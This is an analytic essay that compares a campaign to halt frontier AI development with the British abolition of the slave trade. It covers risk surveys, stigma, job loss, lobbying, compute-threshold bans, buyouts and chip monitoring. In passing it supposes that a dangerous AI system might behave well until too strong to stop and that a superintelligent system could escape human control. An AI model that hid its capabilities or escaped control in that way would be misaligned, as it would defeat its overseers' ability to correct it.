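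The most serious charge against AI is that it might cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In the survey, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop superintelligence. They argue that a 10 per cent risk is far too high, since governments act on dangers hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry.

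The comparison is weaker than it looks, because engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident from tested parts and past failures, while the researchers gave opinions about a machine that does not exist. A government can still take the danger seriously without believing the 10 per cent figure.

Leaders of AI companies have conceded that the technology could be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization", and Sam Altman's description of superintelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Elon Musk has indicated that he develops AI because others would build it without him. American patriots and British merchants made a similar admission about slavery in the 1770s when they blamed each other for it. But admitting a risk concedes less than admitting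 a wrong, because a company can say it is managing the risk.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US wants to turn these admissions into shame. In a satirical post, she imagined someone in 1858, whose uncle owns slaves, complaining that abolitionists are too extreme and asking how he is supposed to find the plantation job he trained for. She was mocking people who fear advanced AI but want to work with the companies that build it. Other supporters of a pause hope that moral stigma will deprive the industry of money, recruits and prestige sooner than any regulation could. Critics reply that slavery had already caused suffering, while an AI catastrophe may never come.

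The Quakers are the best precedent for stigma. They expelled members who stayed in the slave trade, which worked because those merchants valued their membership and shared Quaker beliefs. AI researchers belong to no such body. Stigma could also drive away some of the campaigners' allies. Few people in the British slave trade turned against it, and the best known, the former slave-ship captain John Newton, spoke out more than thirty years after he left the sea. By contrast, more than 1,100 people still working at AI companies have signed a letter asking for help to control the pace of their industry. Shaming everyone at these companies might persuade some to leave, but it might also make the rest less willing to speak out.

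### Victims the public can see

Present harms from AI have identifiable victims, such as the 14-year-old whose family sued Character.AI, but human extinction would have none until it was too late to campaign. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have suggested that campaigners should therefore use AI accidents as warning shots to win a ban on research. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that this would work. Companies can present a small accident as a fault they will fix, a very large one may leave nobody able to respond, and a dangerous system might behave well until it was too strong to stop.

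Sterri and Skjelbred would instead rely on job loss to mobilize people. If AI replaced workers quickly, people would need time to find jobs or retrain, and some would not try because they expected AI to take their next job too. Their anger could unite unions across borders, and struggling small businesses might join them. Together they could demand an international ban on frontier AI research.

The argument depends on jobs disappearing quickly. When they disappear slowly, new ones appear, governments make small concessions, and workers blame themselves for not learning new skills. American job losses so far look more like the slow kind. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, fewer than one job in 700. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US found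 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, and said the gap came from people never being hired. A graduate who gets no reply to an application may not know that AI is the reason, and has no dismissed colleagues to organise with.

Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that, in the short run, campaigners might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a basic income, because workers will not act unless automation hurts them. They admit that this is ethically dubious, but defend it as better than exploiting accidents because society usually lets firms replace workers with machines. They also admit that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, make war more likely, and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI.

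Abolition offers a little support for the underlying idea, because the planters' empty promise of reform in 1797 helped them keep the slave trade for another decade. But abolitionists publicised cruelty and never tried to increase it. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that a campaign that secretly wanted people to lose their jobs would lose workers' trust if the secret got out. They cite the Luddites as an example of workers' anger, but the Luddites lost. Parliament made breaking machines punishable by death in 1812, and factory owners kept installing them.

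Workers have done better by bargaining over particular uses of AI. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months and won limits on how studios use it, without trying to stop anyone from developing it.

Another objection is that dangerous systems may arrive before mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that automation should come first, because investors will not keep paying unless companies sell products. Their answer is weaker now than when they wrote it, because a company with more than $200 billion in hand can afford to keep a model for its own research. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general sale in April 2026.

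### Supporters with nothing to lose

British abolitionists had rich allies with almost no money in slavery. Rich and influential people with no money in AI are harder to find today. Pension funds and ordinary savers own shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, and since November they have been able to buy Anthropic's. Trade unions, churches, many academics, and writers and musicians who object to AI copying their work have less to lose from halting AI, but also less money to spend on politics.

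How much other businesses would lose depends on what campaigners ask for. In Figueroa and Fouka's model, a group joins a campaign only if it values the cause more than the income it would lose. Suppose a bank values a halt at 100 and would lose 200 by giving up AI altogether. It will oppose the campaign, however influential the bank becomes. If the halt covers only new, more powerful models and the bank can keep its current ones, it might lose only 10 and could become a supporter. Manchester's cotton masters were in a similar position when they petitioned against the slave trade, because their mills could still buy slave-grown cotton.

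The most unusual supporters of limits on AI are the people who profit from it. Slave merchants and most established planters opposed the ban of 1807, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all backed a slowdown. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's detailed plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because industry leaders can gain from rules that hold back their competitors, but a person can want such rules and also fear AI. Support from these leaders makes it politically safer for lawmakers to back limits, as the war argument did in 1806. It is less useful for a complete halt, which Amodei opposes.

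### Votes, and the money against them

American politics is closely balanced, a condition that helped the abolitionists in 1807 and the Anti-Saloon League a century later. In 2024 the Republicans won the House by 220 seats to 215. Neither party has made AI its own issue. In July 2025 the Senate voted by 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years.

Campaigners lack a bloc of voters who would change sides over AI. Abolitionists in 1830s Britain had such a bloc in the Dissenters. Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI rules, but few have shown they would vote for a candidate they otherwise disliked to get them.

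Actual spending on AI lobbying is much smaller than the tens of billions of dollars that critics say companies could spend. These critics think earlier protests are a poor guide because no previous campaign faced companies with that capacity. Organisations that lobbied the US government on AI in 2023 spent about $957 million that year on lobbying across all subjects, not only AI. Leading the Future, a political group that supports the industry, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The industry is also divided, and Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in 2026.

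Earlier campaigns also faced opponents with large sums at stake. In 2010 Germany extended the lives of its nuclear plants, which campaigners estimated would bring the owners about €73 billion in extra profit. It reversed the decision a year later, after the Fukushima accident. The West India interest outspent the abolitionists and had members in Parliament, and American slaveholders controlled enough states to block a constitutional amendment. AI companies have no such veto, so they must persuade lawmakers, most of whom are outside the industry.

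AI companies' influence is likely to grow, however. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects them to lobby against restraint and perhaps to use their own systems to sway the public. He cites a report that one AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. Borretti's view that the companies have little political power was truer a few years ago than it is now.

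### A narrow first target

The 1787 committee attacked the slave trade and left slavery itself for later. Scher and colleagues, and later Barnett, propose a similarly limited ban, which would forbid training more powerful models but let people keep using existing ones.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Monitoring training is easier than monitoring use, because a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run.

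This target would affect owners more than users. Companies had already passed the limit by 2025, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. Companies could sell their existing models but could not train better ones in the usual way, and their investors are paying for better models. The ban of 1807 had the same effect on planters with uncleared land in Trinidad, who kept their enslaved workers but lost the chance to expand.

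The proposal would also have to cover research, because better methods let a company train the same model with fewer operations. Barnett quotes estimates that the number needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today, it would fit under the limit after about four years at the slower rate and little more than one at the faster. Both papers therefore propose that governments restrict some AI research and interview researchers to check compliance. Restricting what scientists may study would provoke opposition that a rule about large data centres would not.

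A campaign could choose a smaller target, such as the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei has proposed. Sterri and Skjelbred warn against banning deployment alone, because companies would keep improving their models in private and be increasingly tempted to release them.

### Buying out the owners

Parliament paid slaveholders about 44 per cent of the value of the people they enslaved. The same share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined value would be $1.2 trillion, a little under a quarter of the US government's yearly revenue of about $5 trillion. Britain's £20 million payment was about 40 per cent of its yearly revenue. By that measure, the United States could compensate the two companies' owners more easily than Britain compensated its slaveholders.

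The comparison makes a buyout look cheaper than it would be, because Google, Meta and the chipmakers would also lose money and ask for compensation. Including Nvidia at its October 2025 value raises the bill to $3.4 trillion. A government might pay nothing, as when Prohibition closed American breweries, first in some states and then nationwide. Courts usually let governments regulate a business without compensating it, unless the rule takes its property or destroys nearly all the property's value. Germany eventually agreed to pay its power companies about €2.4 billion over the nuclear phase-out, a small fraction of the extra profit they had expected in 2010.

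The cost of compensating AI investors would depend on timing. Compensation at November 2026 market values would pay them for profits that nobody has yet earned. A serious threat of legislation would lower market values before compensation was set, but they might also rise if investors came to expect payment. Some voters would resent the payments, as some resented paying planters in 1833, because the recipients would include some of the richest people in the world.

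### Enforcing a halt on rivals

Britain never had full power over its rivals, and spent half a century securing treaties that let it search their ships. Governments that wanted to halt AI would start with more control than Britain had, because the industry depends on equipment that is hard to make and hide. A few factories produce nearly all advanced AI chips, using machines and memory from a few suppliers, and most of the computing power is in a small number of large data centres.

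Scher and colleagues propose that governments find existing chips, record new ones as they leave the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would check that the monitored chips ran existing models and did not train new ones. The limit on unmonitored chips resembles a rule in British treaties that let courts condemn a ship for carrying shackles even when it had no captives aboard.

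Barnett lists ways governments could lose this hold and judges how reversible each is. Companies' political influence is reversible. A wide spread of chips, through smuggling or ordinary sales, would be difficult to undo, as would public dependence on AI. Better training methods would be almost impossible to undo, because researchers would still know them. A dangerous model, once trained, would be the worst case. The files of a leading open model take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

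Superintelligence is also harder to halt than the slave trade because a partial halt may not be enough. Britain's ban did good even while rivals kept trading, because every captive whom traders did not ship was a gain. But if one superintelligent system could escape human control, a halt that covers nine companies out of ten may only delay that outcome. Limits on deepfakes or on chatbots for children are more like Britain's ban, because each country that adopts them protects its own people.

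China is therefore the hardest part of the problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that an agreement between the two countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years. China has less computing power than the United States. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest. This gap could make Chinese leaders more willing to accept a halt, since it would stop the United States from extending its lead, or less willing, if they thought a halt would keep China behind.

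Borretti argues that China's leaders can understand the danger as well as anyone and do not want to destroy themselves. There is some sign that they take it seriously. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten human survival. But China gives up nothing by publishing an essay, while inspection would open its military data centres to foreigners. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear weapons under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

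Both papers accept that force might be needed against a country that refused. Britain used it against Brazil in 1850 but backed down over Cuba when the United States protested. Neither China nor the United States could use force against the other as Britain did against Brazil.

### Whether there is enough time

A campaign that began with the open letter of 2023 would win in 2043 if it took as long as the one against the slave trade, and in 2069 if it took as long as the one for emancipation. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI systems will be able to automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. If those forecasts are right, AI could be improving itself within ten years of the letter, half the time abolitionists needed to win their first general ban.

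Campaigns can move faster than abolition did. Europe turned against GM crops in about three years, and the EU banned sexual deepfake tools less than a year after the Grok scandal. But neither victory required much sacrifice or a rival power's consent. A halt to AI may also become harder each year as chips spread and training methods improve. The twenty years abolitionists took did not make the slave trade harder to abolish, although hundreds of thousands more people were enslaved in that time.

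Barnett thinks nobody will be able to identify the point of no return until after it has passed. He therefore wants governments to track chips, keep chip production in a few places, and make companies report what their models can do, all before deciding whether to halt anything. These steps would cost the industry little compared with a ban, so they are easier to win. They would also let a later government check on its rivals from the first day of a halt, which Parliament could not do in 1807.
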